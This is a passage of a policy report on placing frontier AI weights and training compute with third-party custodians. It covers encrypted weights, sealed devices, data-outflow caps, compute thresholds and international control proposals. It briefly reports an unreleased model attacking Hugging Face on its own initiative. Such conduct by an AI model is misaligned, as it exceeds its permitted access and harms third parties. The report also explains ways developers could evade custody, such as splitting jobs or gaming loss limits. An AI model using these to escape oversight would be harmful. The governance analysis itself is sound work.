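Aarne and Petrie also expect commercial chips to fall short of what rival states would need. Chip companies rush to release products before their competitors, so they compromise on security testing, and most buyers cannot judge how secure the chips are. Aarne and Petrie would prefer open designs that experts from several countries review in detail. If the countries could not agree on one design, each bloc could build its own protective enclosure, one inside the other, so that nobody could reach the chip without defeating both.

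### Encrypting weights during training

The Weight Custody Manifest starts from a finished model, which its builder has already held in readable form. Model locking would start before the model is finished. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a version in which a secure processor controls everything that passes in and out of an AI chip and encrypts any weights that leave it, so the developer would never possess a readable copy. The outside body that grants the deployment key could be a regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators.

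This would bring custody much closer to being exclusive, because the developer would have no old copies to delete. But it would require modified chips and a law confining large training runs to them. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that the necessary research would take one to five years. Until the modified chips had replaced most existing ones, a developer could avoid the lock by training on older hardware.

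The lock would not prevent the developer from misusing the model inside its own data centre, as the paper acknowledges. This is a serious problem because the developer must be able to test the model, and testing means giving it tasks. A developer with unlimited testing rights could have the model write code, plan experiments and help to build its successor, all without a deployment key. The outside body would have to limit the number or kind of tests, and the chips would have to enforce those limits. Inspectors could confirm that a data centre uses locking chips, and an unauthorised public release would be obvious, but private use disguised as testing would be much harder to recognise.

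### Sealed devices for running a model

A trusted execution environment on an ordinary chip depends on dozens of other components, and an attacker who compromises any of them may be able to reach the weights. Gekker and colleagues therefore propose a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and performs every calculation that uses them. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions that an attacker could use to copy data. Outsiders could do little except send it requests and receive answers.

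Inside the module, the weights would sit in memory that the device can write only once. Questions, intermediate results and answers would be kept in a separate memory, with fixed pathways between the two so that no weights could cross into it. An independent circuit would watch the calculation and raise an alarm if the chip did anything outside its permitted operations. The module would also erase its secrets if it detected physical intrusion.

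Banks and certificate authorities already keep encryption keys in sealed devices called hardware security modules. Those devices do simple calculations, but a secure weight module would have to contain the equivalent of a full AI chip. Gekker and colleagues want the module to run less than 10 percent slower than an unprotected chip. They cite estimates of 18 months to four years for developing tamper resistance that could withstand attacks by a state, and expect the complete module to be several years from production. The current American standard for hardware security modules, FIPS 140-3, was not explicitly designed to resist attacks by states.

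Someone also has to generate and hold the module's own keys. In today's trusted execution environments, the hardware vendor does this by default, so every lock built on them depends partly on the vendor's honesty. A Chinese developer might not accept a lock that relied on an American chip company, even if a neutral body ran the broker. Gekker and colleagues think secure weight modules may need a different arrangement, but leave open what it should be.

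| Mechanism | When the lock takes effect | Who could act as custodian | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment with a key broker | After training, when the builder encrypts the weights | Whoever runs the broker and writes its policy | Chips on sale |
| Weight Custody Manifest | After training, when the builder encrypts the weights | The custodian that signs the manifest and runs the broker | Preview; OPAQUE reports runs on real chips |
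| Model locking | During training | The outside body that issues keys | Proposal; one to five years of research, by a 2024 estimate |
| Secure weight module | When someone loads the weights into the device | Undecided | Proposal; several years from production |

### Five levels of security

Hardware locks are of little use if an attacker can bribe the person who approves measurements or tamper with chips before they arrive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, grades a developer's defences as a whole by the strongest attacker they could probably stop.

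| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who attack opportunistically, with moderate effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading cyber powers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers |

No public audit shows where each company stands. In the most recent assessment, the Institute for Progress (IFP) concluded in August 2026 that AI companies cannot prevent well-resourced, state-backed groups from stealing their weights, which places the companies below level 4. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were completing level 2 and moving into level 3, while the most advanced might be starting on level 4. The speaker said this was a personal estimate, since the companies do not publish the information.

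Guidance for the lower levels is now detailed enough to follow. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against 31 kinds of attack and estimates that an organisation could put them in place within six to 12 months. A developer below level 3 could therefore reach it without waiting for new hardware.

Level 5 is much further away. The first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), was published in May 2026. It concentrates on work that companies must plan years in advance, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. A company that ignores these requirements now may have to rebuild later. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, judges in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that the data centres now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state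 attackers. It adds that many will be outside the West, where they will be especially vulnerable.

Poor security at the developers strengthens the case for moving weights to a better guarded place, but it does not show that a custodian could provide one. A custodian would face the same attackers, and if it held several companies' models it would be a more attractive target than any of them. It would need to reach at least level 4 before taking custody, or the transfer would mainly make the weights easier to steal by gathering them in one place.

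### A secure cluster in a government facility

IFP proposes that the US Department of War, intelligence agencies, the government's AI testing centre and federally funded research organisations agree on security guidelines and then build a prototype cluster at security level 4 or 5 in a government facility. The cluster would first run sensitive government applications. If the danger became great enough, companies could move their most sensitive weights there.

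The pilot would be a data centre for running finished models, equipped with hardware donated by American companies. IFP cites RAND's estimates of $37 million to $50 million for a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million for an enterprise-scale version. Even the larger version would cost about as much as the computing, data and engineering for a frontier model, which Gekker and colleagues put at hundreds of millions of dollars. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) provides a level 5 design that divides the facility into separate zones and uses data diodes, which let data through in only one direction.

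Of these proposals, this one comes closest to third-party custody of a whole model, with a government as custodian. Controlling the building would also address the physical attacks described above, since nobody from the developer could take a chip away and work on it. A secure cluster could also be used to evaluate models that might try to escape. IFP mentions an unreleased OpenAI model that attacked the AI company Hugging Face on its own initiative.

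The proposal leaves out two things that custody would need. IFP wants to protect American models from foreign theft, and does not ask companies to delete their own copies after a transfer. The proposal also does not cover training. The pilot would only run finished models, so the developer would still train the next one in its own data centre, at whatever level of security it had reached.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

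A facility can also make theft slower by capping the amount of data that leaves it. The cap works because a frontier model's weights are enormous compared with the text that the model writes. Suppose that a facility holds Kimi K3 at one byte per weight, or 2.8 terabytes, and lets out no more than 10 gigabytes a day:

2,800 gigabytes ÷ 10 gigabytes per day = 280 days

At 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need more than nine months to copy out the larger file, even if the facility sent out nothing else. The published file, at 1.56 terabytes, would take 156 days. If legitimate traffic used nine of the 10 gigabytes each day, the larger file would take more than seven and a half years.

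The delay gives guards time to notice the theft and lowers the value of what the thief gets. IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months. A thief who took 280 days to steal a model might end up with one no better than a model available for free.

The cap hardly restricts a testing facility but would hamper a large commercial service. At roughly four bytes of text per token, 10 gigabytes is about 2.5 billion tokens, enough to send 2.5 million people a thousand tokens each per day. A service with hundreds of millions of users would need a much higher cap, and images and video would use it up sooner.

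The calculation holds only if data leaving by any route counts towards the same cap. A stolen disk or a backup in another building bypasses the cap. If four sites hold the same model and each has its own cap of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief with access to all four could take a quarter of the file from each and finish in 70 days. Compressing the weights to half their size would cut the time to 35 days, but would probably reduce the model's quality somewhat.

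An outflow limit also lets small secrets through. One of GRAM's capability modules is 98 megabytes, about 1 percent of a day's allowance, and a decryption key is far smaller. The limit can therefore protect a whole frontier model, but not the compact pieces and keys that would make custody cheap. Nor can it protect the developer's training methods, which might fit in a short document. RAND treats protecting such insights as a separate problem, with its own five levels and 44 kinds of attack.

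The cap also doesn't distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, and a working cyberattack may be only a few kilobytes long. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers, all of which leave by the approved route. Gekker and colleagues suggest that a secure weight module should limit how much its answers reveal, for instance by withholding the model's reasoning and the exact probabilities behind each word, adding small random errors, and watching for suspicious patterns of requests. They say that decades of research made it safe to use a key inside a hardware security module, but that no equivalent research exists for AI models.

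## Training on chips that a third party controls

A custodian that controlled the training chips could act before there were any weights to steal or misuse, which is earlier than one that guarded only finished models. It would decide which of a developer's jobs could run and what could leave the building afterwards. No frontier developer appears to train under such an arrangement yet. Cloud companies and a few sites in the Gulf already do parts of this work, but for commercial reasons or to satisfy US export controls.

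### How a job would run

A training job would go through five steps:

1. The developer requests chips. It tells the custodian who will work on the job, how many chips they need, for how long and for what purpose.
2. The developer submits the training program, the data, and any existing weights from which the training will start.
3. The custodian checks the submission for forbidden data, hidden ways of sending files out, and signs that the job is larger than the request. It may run a small version first.
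4. The custodian runs the job. The developer watches an agreed set of measurements and sends corrections when something breaks.
5. The custodian releases the permitted outputs, such as test scores. The weights can stay in the building, where the developer sends them requests, or leave in encrypted form for approved hardware. If tests find little danger, the custodian can hand them over outright.

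Shared supercomputers already follow much of this routine. King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), in Saudi Arabia, runs one called Shaheen III, which has a section with ordinary processors and another with 2,800 Nvidia AI chips. KAUST's *Supercomputing Core Laboratory High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions* (2024) sets the rules for the ordinary section. Researchers submit a detailed proposal, which a committee must support and a vice-president must approve. Staff check users and their organisations against a US government list of restricted parties. The rules forbid military, intelligence and weapons work. Project leaders report at least every three months, and the university deletes a project's data two months after its computing allowance expires.

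Users of the AI chips log in through a virtual desktop and face restrictions when they travel to certain countries, according to KAUST's *Shaheen III GPU*. Each user can have up to 64 chips and must justify any request for more. Each job can run for at most 24 hours, according to KAUST's *Shaheen III GPU Partition* (2026), so a longer run has to save its weights and continue as a new job.

These rules mostly concern who the users are and what they say they are studying. That may be enough for scientists who publish their results. A frontier custodian would also have to examine the program and the data, because a job can do something other than its stated purpose.

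### What the custodian would learn

| Step | What the custodian must see | Trade secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Number of chips, length of the run, people involved | Size and likely date of the next model |
| Submission and check | Program, data and starting weights | Model design, training methods, choice and mixture of data |
| Run | Chip use, network traffic, faults and restarts | How efficiently the developer trains, and how often runs fail |
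| Release | Test results and every file that leaves | Abilities of an unreleased model |

The data may be the most valuable of these secrets. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed to reach a given performance 12-fold, while better model designs and training settings reduced it 3.7-fold. The relative gains may differ for private methods at frontier scale. If they are similar, a custodian that searched the training data for dangerous material would see the information most valuable to a competitor.

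Developers do show sensitive material to outsiders they trust. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with its researchers, then redacted much of METR's published report. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". A custodian would hold the actual training program and data. A leak could help other people train dangerous models on fewer chips, outside anyone's custody.

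Dividing the checks between two groups would limit what each learns. A small team of reviewers could read the program and approve its fingerprint. The data centre's staff would see only the size and timing of the run and an attestation that the approved program was running in shielded memory. Each correction to the program would need a new approval. If a 29-day run needed ten corrections and the chips stood idle for a day each time, the run would take about a third longer.

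### Chips that switch between jobs

Custody of training compute is complicated because developers can switch the same chips between training, experiments and customers' requests. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports one estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and another that 44 percent of its compute went to inference, which is equivalent to 220,000 chips. If each performs 400 trillion (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) useful operations per second, they can complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 13 days. If a custodian had taken only the chips used for training, OpenAI could still have trained a very large model by suspending its services for two weeks.

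Reinforcement learning combines inference and weight updates in a single job. The model makes practice attempts through inference, and only the updates that follow change its weights. A chip generating practice code does much the same calculations as one generating code for a customer.

A custodian could not simply leave reinforcement learning to the developer. The usual measure of pretraining, the earlier stage, is loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 and o3 had 0.902, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on an index of general capability. A custodian that supervised only pretraining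 would have seen almost no difference between them.

Inference also helps build new models. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Those agents run on finished models, so a rule that covered only training would not cover their work.

### Dividing by chip, by job size or by type of work

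Dividing by chip is the simplest option. The custodian controls every large cluster of advanced chips, so nobody has to decide whether a job counts as training, but the custodian also has to handle customers' requests and a great deal of other ordinary business. The leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Taking custody of only their chips would therefore probably leave more than half of the total outside custody, some of it available to rent. Extending custody to all large clusters would affect many companies that never train a large model.

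If the custodian handled only large training jobs, developers could do small experiments freely, but they could also divide a large job into small ones. KAUST's standard limits of 64 chips and 24 hours allow about 2.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per job. A chain of about 4,500 such jobs, each starting from the weights the last one saved, would total 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That would take one KAUST user more than 12 years, but a company with more chips per job could do it in weeks. The custodian would therefore have to add up all the training that produced a set of weights. It would also have to decide whether to include the training of any larger model that the developer distilled them from.

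If the work were divided by type, the custodian would run the jobs that change weights and the developer would run the rest. In reinforcement learning, the jobs that change weights could be a small part of the total. Suppose a run takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and four-fifths of them are spent generating the model's attempts at tasks. The developer could generate the attempts on its own chips and send them to the custodian, which would use 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to adjust the weights. The custodian would need few chips, but so would a developer trying to evade the arrangement, because 2,000 undeclared chips could make the same adjustments in 29 days.

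Sorting work by type also requires judgement. Soni reports that Anthropic counted about 6 percent of its research compute in a sample week of July 2026 as safety work. It counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work. A company that wanted to keep jobs away from a custodian would have reason to count doubtful cases as safety work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to let embedded outside evaluators monitor such figures.

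A combination of rules is probably more practical than any single rule. The custodian could control whole clusters above a certain size, let inference run on them with light checks, and examine every job that changes weights. It would still have to choose the size threshold, which depends on how much computation a dangerous model needs.

### What a compute threshold would catch

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the American AI Diffusion Framework, since rescinded, used 10<sup>26</sup>. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second each, 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second between them. The higher threshold would take them

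10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>19</sup>) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Few organisations could assemble that many chips, but the number needed for the same result falls as algorithms and data improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into one scale so that they could compare models from different years. They estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. After two years, the same result would need

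10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 6<sup>2</sup> = 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

The table compares this with two slower rates. The older estimate is a tenfold fall every two years, and multiplying Patel and Han's two figures gives a 44-fold improvement over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

| Improvement in efficiency | Operations for the same result after two years | Chips needed to finish in 29 days |
|---|---|---|
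| Sixfold a year | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2,800 |
| Tenfold every two years | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10,000 |
| 1.9-fold a year | 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 28,000 |

At the fastest rate, a machine the size of KAUST's could do in late 2028 what takes 100,000 chips today. A custodian would then have to control university supercomputers as well as the largest companies' data centres, and would also have to worry about small hidden clusters. *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a paper by the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, cites an estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million chips, counted in H100 equivalents, into China by the end of 2025. A cluster of 2,800 chips, the size of KAUST's, would need less than 1 percent of even the low end of that range.

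The slowest rate would give a custodian more time, but it is probably too low for frontier models. Patel and Han studied only pretraining, with public methods and at most 10<sup>19</sup> operations per model, so their result doesn't cover reinforcement learning or methods that developers keep secret.

A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is already too high to cover most of one leading developer's models. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, counting reinforcement learning. Many took considerably fewer. The post calls this bad news for international agreements that rely on tracking compute. A reply points out that the largest models, Claude Fable and Claude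 Mythos, may still have exceeded the threshold. If so, a custodian would have received those two but had no claim to most of the others.

Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs since June 2026, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish expects this to bring in more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals', because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Any fixed threshold therefore has a flaw, since a developer that learns to train with less computation can escape custody without making its models any safer.

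A lower threshold would give the custodian many more training runs to handle. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to handle many models or keep raising the threshold. But raising it would exempt increasingly capable models as training efficiency improved.

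Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the danger. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon stays dangerous after better models appear, so a threshold meant to catch it has to fall. For hacking, defenders with newer models may fix the flaws that an older model can exploit, which is some reason to let the threshold rise.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute thresholds only to pick out models for closer examination, and deciding on precautions afterwards. If a developer had trained the model on its own chips, that examination would come too late for custody, because the developer would already have the weights. The custodian would therefore have to run every training job above a fairly low threshold, test the weights saved during training, and return the harmless models to the developer.

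OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on loss instead of compute. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such limits would help, though less than other measures, and warn that developers could cheat. For example, a very capable model built never to use the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit. A custodian with the training data could notice this trick. It could also test the finished model directly, which is closer to Kaplan's preference for combining capability tests with embedded auditors and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor.

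### Cloud companies as custodians

Cloud companies already do much of what a custodian of chips would do. Anthropic, for example, trains on computers that belong to Amazon and Google. A cloud company assigns the chips, measures their use for billing, and can cut off a customer, but it does not have a custodian's duty to refuse dangerous jobs.

Current proposals mostly concern who the customer is. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would extend export controls to people who use American chips over a network. Alvarez & Marsal want data centre operators and intermediaries to report periodically who uses their chips and for what, with independent checks.

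Identity checks should be easier for large training jobs than for API access, because there are far fewer customers. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold two models from all foreign nationals. The company could not reliably determine each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers the same day. A cloud company with a few dozen large training customers could investigate each one, though a customer can conceal its identity by using a subsidiary. American and Singaporean authorities have investigated a cloud provider in South-East Asia over whether it gave Chinese users access to restricted chips in this way.

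A cloud company can know who its customer is without knowing what the customer is training, and it is badly placed to find out. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop their own models, so a developer that let them read its code would be giving its methods to a competitor. They also lose revenue whenever they refuse a job. A developer can rent from several providers, each of which sees only its own share of the work. If a developer split a project of 10<sup>26</sup> operations equally among five providers, each would record 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Google also trains on its own chips, so if a rule made cloud companies the custodians, Google would be its own custodian.

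### Security arrangements in the Gulf

The US government lets some institutions in the Gulf import advanced chips on condition that they control who uses them. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that the Commerce Department had approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Even at the speed assumed above, which is low for Blackwell chips, 35,000 of them could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 83 days.

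G42 meets these conditions through what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment. The UAE's ambassador to Washington describes it as a set of physical and cybersecurity rules with regular audits and third-party checks (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). The US State Department called it "already operational" in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

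G42 is also testing a "common operating picture", which would let US partners monitor the use of American chips in the UAE in real time. *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, from the UAE Embassy, describes cryptographic tracking of every token and job. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, told Congress that this was a voluntary pilot (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). G42 could presumably end the pilot, although its licence conditions would still apply.

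KAUST took ownership of its AI chips in October 2025 under the conditions of a US export licence, according to Zawya. A paper by Alvarez & Marsal gives the fullest account of its controls. KAUST adapted a project committee it had run since 2009 and added checks on how people use the chips, rules for data, and controls on AI models. A third-party security consultant approved by the US Commerce Department oversees the site. The paper's general design also calls for approval of each project, authorisation of individual jobs, and controls on the export of trained weights, which would come closest to the custody of outputs described above.

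Alvarez & Marsal have an interest in the paper's recommendation to make approved consultants a regular part of export control. They disclose that their team is the approved consultant at KAUST and helped to design G42's environment while at another firm. The paper also argues that the controls do not hold back performance. One of its examples is weak because it credits G42's environment with Med42, a medical language model, but the announcement it cites dates from October 2023, before the American and UAE governments unveiled their AI partnership in May 2025.

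KAUST's user guides confirm the restricted login and the limits on jobs, and its terms for the ordinary processors confirm the screening of users. None of these documents explains how staff would check a model's weights before they leave.

The Gulf arrangements are designed to keep restricted users, especially Chinese ones, away from American chips. The public descriptions mention no limit on how capable a model an approved customer may train. The operators also own their chips. Alvarez & Marsal consider this an advantage, because an outside provider cannot withdraw the computing as Anthropic withdrew its models in June 2026. But it weakens custody, because the US government can refuse to license more chips but cannot itself stop a run that has begun. The sponsor of the Chip Security Act, another bill before Congress, has suggested chips that work only while they have a valid licence, which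 would expire unless renewed. The issuer of the licences could then halt a training run in a building that someone else owned.

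## Proposals for an international custodian

Four recent proposals describe in detail how countries might share control of frontier AI, but none would place models or chips with a neutral custodian. Two would create a project that member countries own jointly. One would put chips under inspection, and one would let the United States and China each shut down the other's data centres. They are still relevant to custody because each has to specify who can stop the machines and what developers keep.

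### Plan A: data centres within a rival's reach

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario of what the group thinks governments should do rather than a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the two governments would bring chips under control. They would jointly supervise the few factories that make new ones. They would trace existing chips through sales records and searches for large data centres, which by the scenario's estimate would find 98.5 percent of them. All these chips would then go to licensed data centres that each side could audit. Existing companies would keep training and selling models there, under a capability ceiling that both governments would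 raise together. Each country would regulate its own companies, as Rodriguez and Cox note, so there would be no global regulator.

If the deal collapsed, the United States and China would have many more chips than when they signed it, and could race to superintelligence much faster. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project describes two safeguards in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Each country's new chips would need a regular code from the other country to keep working. Each country would also build its new data centres near the other, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. In a crisis each could seize the other's sites, but Kokotajlo expects the staff would destroy the chips first. The group calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

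This plan is mutual control by rivals, not third-party custody. Companies would publish their training methods but keep their weights and customers, and a hostile government would be able to stop their machines. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the plan's individual authors give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and that they put the chance of such a deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent.

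### Intelsat for AGI: joint ownership with an American majority

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an organisation modelled on Intelsat, which governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The organisation would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The author calls the note a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

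The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. Taiwan matters to that supply at least as much, but Forethought leaves it off the list of founders to make it easier for China to join later. The organisation would hire one or more AI companies to do the work and would own the resulting models. Half of its chips would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

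Each member's votes would be proportional to its ownership share. The United States would have 52 percent, and the other eight founders would have 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that follow the rules, and later members could buy the remaining 23 percent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

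That limit on American power is weaker than it looks. Companies could buy shares but could not vote. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and only voting shares counted, the American share of the vote would be

52 ÷ (100 − 23) = 67.5 percent

This is just over two-thirds, so the only remaining check on the United States in major decisions would be the requirement that six founders agree. The draft treaty at the end of Forethought's note omits that requirement.

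The physical safeguards distribute power differently from the voting rules. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, if this proves technically feasible, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them. The United States could not decrypt a model by itself, but six other founders could do so without the United States, even though they could never outvote it. The leaders of every founding country would also have switches to shut down the data centres. Forethought does not specify whether one leader could use them alone. If so, New Zealand could halt the whole project by itself. Otherwise, the power to halt it would depend on how many leaders had to agree.

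These safeguards are aimed mainly at the United States, which might otherwise take full control of the data centres once they had produced AGI. But half the chips would be there, and a single readable copy taken from one of those sites would make the other founders' parts worthless.

Developers outside the project could train models with up to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Above that, they would need the organisation's approval and would have to show that they were not giving the model a meaningful ability to automate AI research. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a tenth of this limit, so companies could continue to build models like today's best without the project's permission. Forethought would let the organisation change the limit as methods improve, and the organisation would probably have to lower it immediately.

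The organisation would give Japan or Germany a way to restrain the United States. China would see it as a rival's project, though one it could buy into. Countries that stayed out but kept to the training limit would get API access to models, a share of the profits, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty.

### An allied partnership on the model of a fighter jet

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also proposes a project led by the United States, modelled on the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. In that programme, the American company Lockheed Martin did the main work and allies shared the cost. The allies were divided into three tiers, which reflected how much each country paid, how much technology it received, and how early it got its aircraft. Belfield acknowledges that the programme became notorious for delays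 and overspending.

The partnership would pool money for clusters too expensive for any one company, and firms would take part for profit. Belfield compares it with leaving development to companies or to a single government, and ranks the three options on seven qualities by personal judgement. The partnership comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy. It comes second to a national project on security, because more people would have access, and last on feasibility.

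China would not be a member of the partnership. Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of espionage, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of five phases. Ownership would therefore be shared among countries on one side, as it largely would be under Forethought's proposal.

Such a partnership could pass finished models to licensed companies. It could enforce the withdrawal of a licence only if it had given the company API access, or encrypted weights that run on approved hardware, instead of readable copies.

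### The MIRI agreement: monitored chips and a ban on large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping frontier development, possibly for decades. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, to which they could later admit other countries.

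| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Prohibited |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> | No restriction |

The ban would start at a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold. It would have prevented the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. People could keep using existing models.

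Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to these sites. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second each, 16 chips would reach the lower threshold in

10<sup>22</sup> ÷ (16 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days

They would need about five years to reach the upper one. A small group could therefore avoid monitoring fairly easily, but it could not break the ban in a reasonable time without getting more chips.

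This is mainly a monitoring agreement, though it comes close to custody of a facility in that developers could not start a medium-sized training run without outside approval. It does not transfer existing models or their keys to anyone else, because its purpose is to prevent new models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would not be enough if somebody had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or substantially automate AI research. Governments would then have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive measures. Amodei says AI has already begun to speed up AI research, so an agreement signed now might need those measures from the start.

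The table compares the four designs.

| | Plan A | Intelsat for AGI | Allied partnership | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the parties control | The ability to stop a rival's chips | Models, in encrypted parts, and chips | Shared clusters | Chips, through inspection |
| Where | New sites near the rival, such as Mongolia and Canada | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | Allied countries | Monitored sites |
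| Who decides | The United States and China, by bargaining | Members, with 52% of votes for the United States | The United States, with allies and companies taking part | Council of the United States and China |
| Who can stop the machines | The rival | Leaders of the founding countries | The partners | The coalition and its inspectors |
| What developers keep | Weights and customers, but not secret methods | Contracts with the project, and outside training up to 10<sup>27</sup> operations | A share of the work and the profits | Existing models and smaller training runs |
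| Type of arrangement | Mutual control by rivals | Joint ownership | Joint ownership | Monitoring |

### What host countries would want

Building data centres abroad involves countries that did not make the deal. Friedman objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although each has its own interests. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes another critic, Kyle Corbitt, who cannot imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in Canada, least of all so that the United States could easily attack them. Mowshowitz does not think this is an especially hard part of the plan, provided the economics work.

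Kokotajlo replies that if Canada refuses, the negotiators can pick another country. He expects some to volunteer, because hosting would bring money and influence to countries that might otherwise gain little from AI. Mongolia, for instance, could demand to see what happens inside the data centres, or to own some of them.

Inside Mongolia reports that the government's "Sovereign by Design" strategy aims to build domestic AI infrastructure and local skills, so that the country does not depend entirely on foreign suppliers. Hosting a site full of American chips that stop when China withholds a code would do little for that aim unless Mongolia owned some of the chips, so it would probably ask for a share of them.

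A host country that owned part of a site, or controlled who entered it, would be the closest thing to a third-party custodian in Plan A. But Plan A depends on each rival being able to reach the other's sites quickly. A host strong enough to keep the rival out would remove the deterrent. A weaker host would have to accept, before construction began, that a foreign power might seize part of its territory. Kokotajlo's answer about finding a willing country does not address this conflict. Exchanging codes avoids the conflict because a country can withhold a code from anywhere, but the deal then depends entirely on nobody finding a way to disable the lock.

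### How the parties would settle disputes

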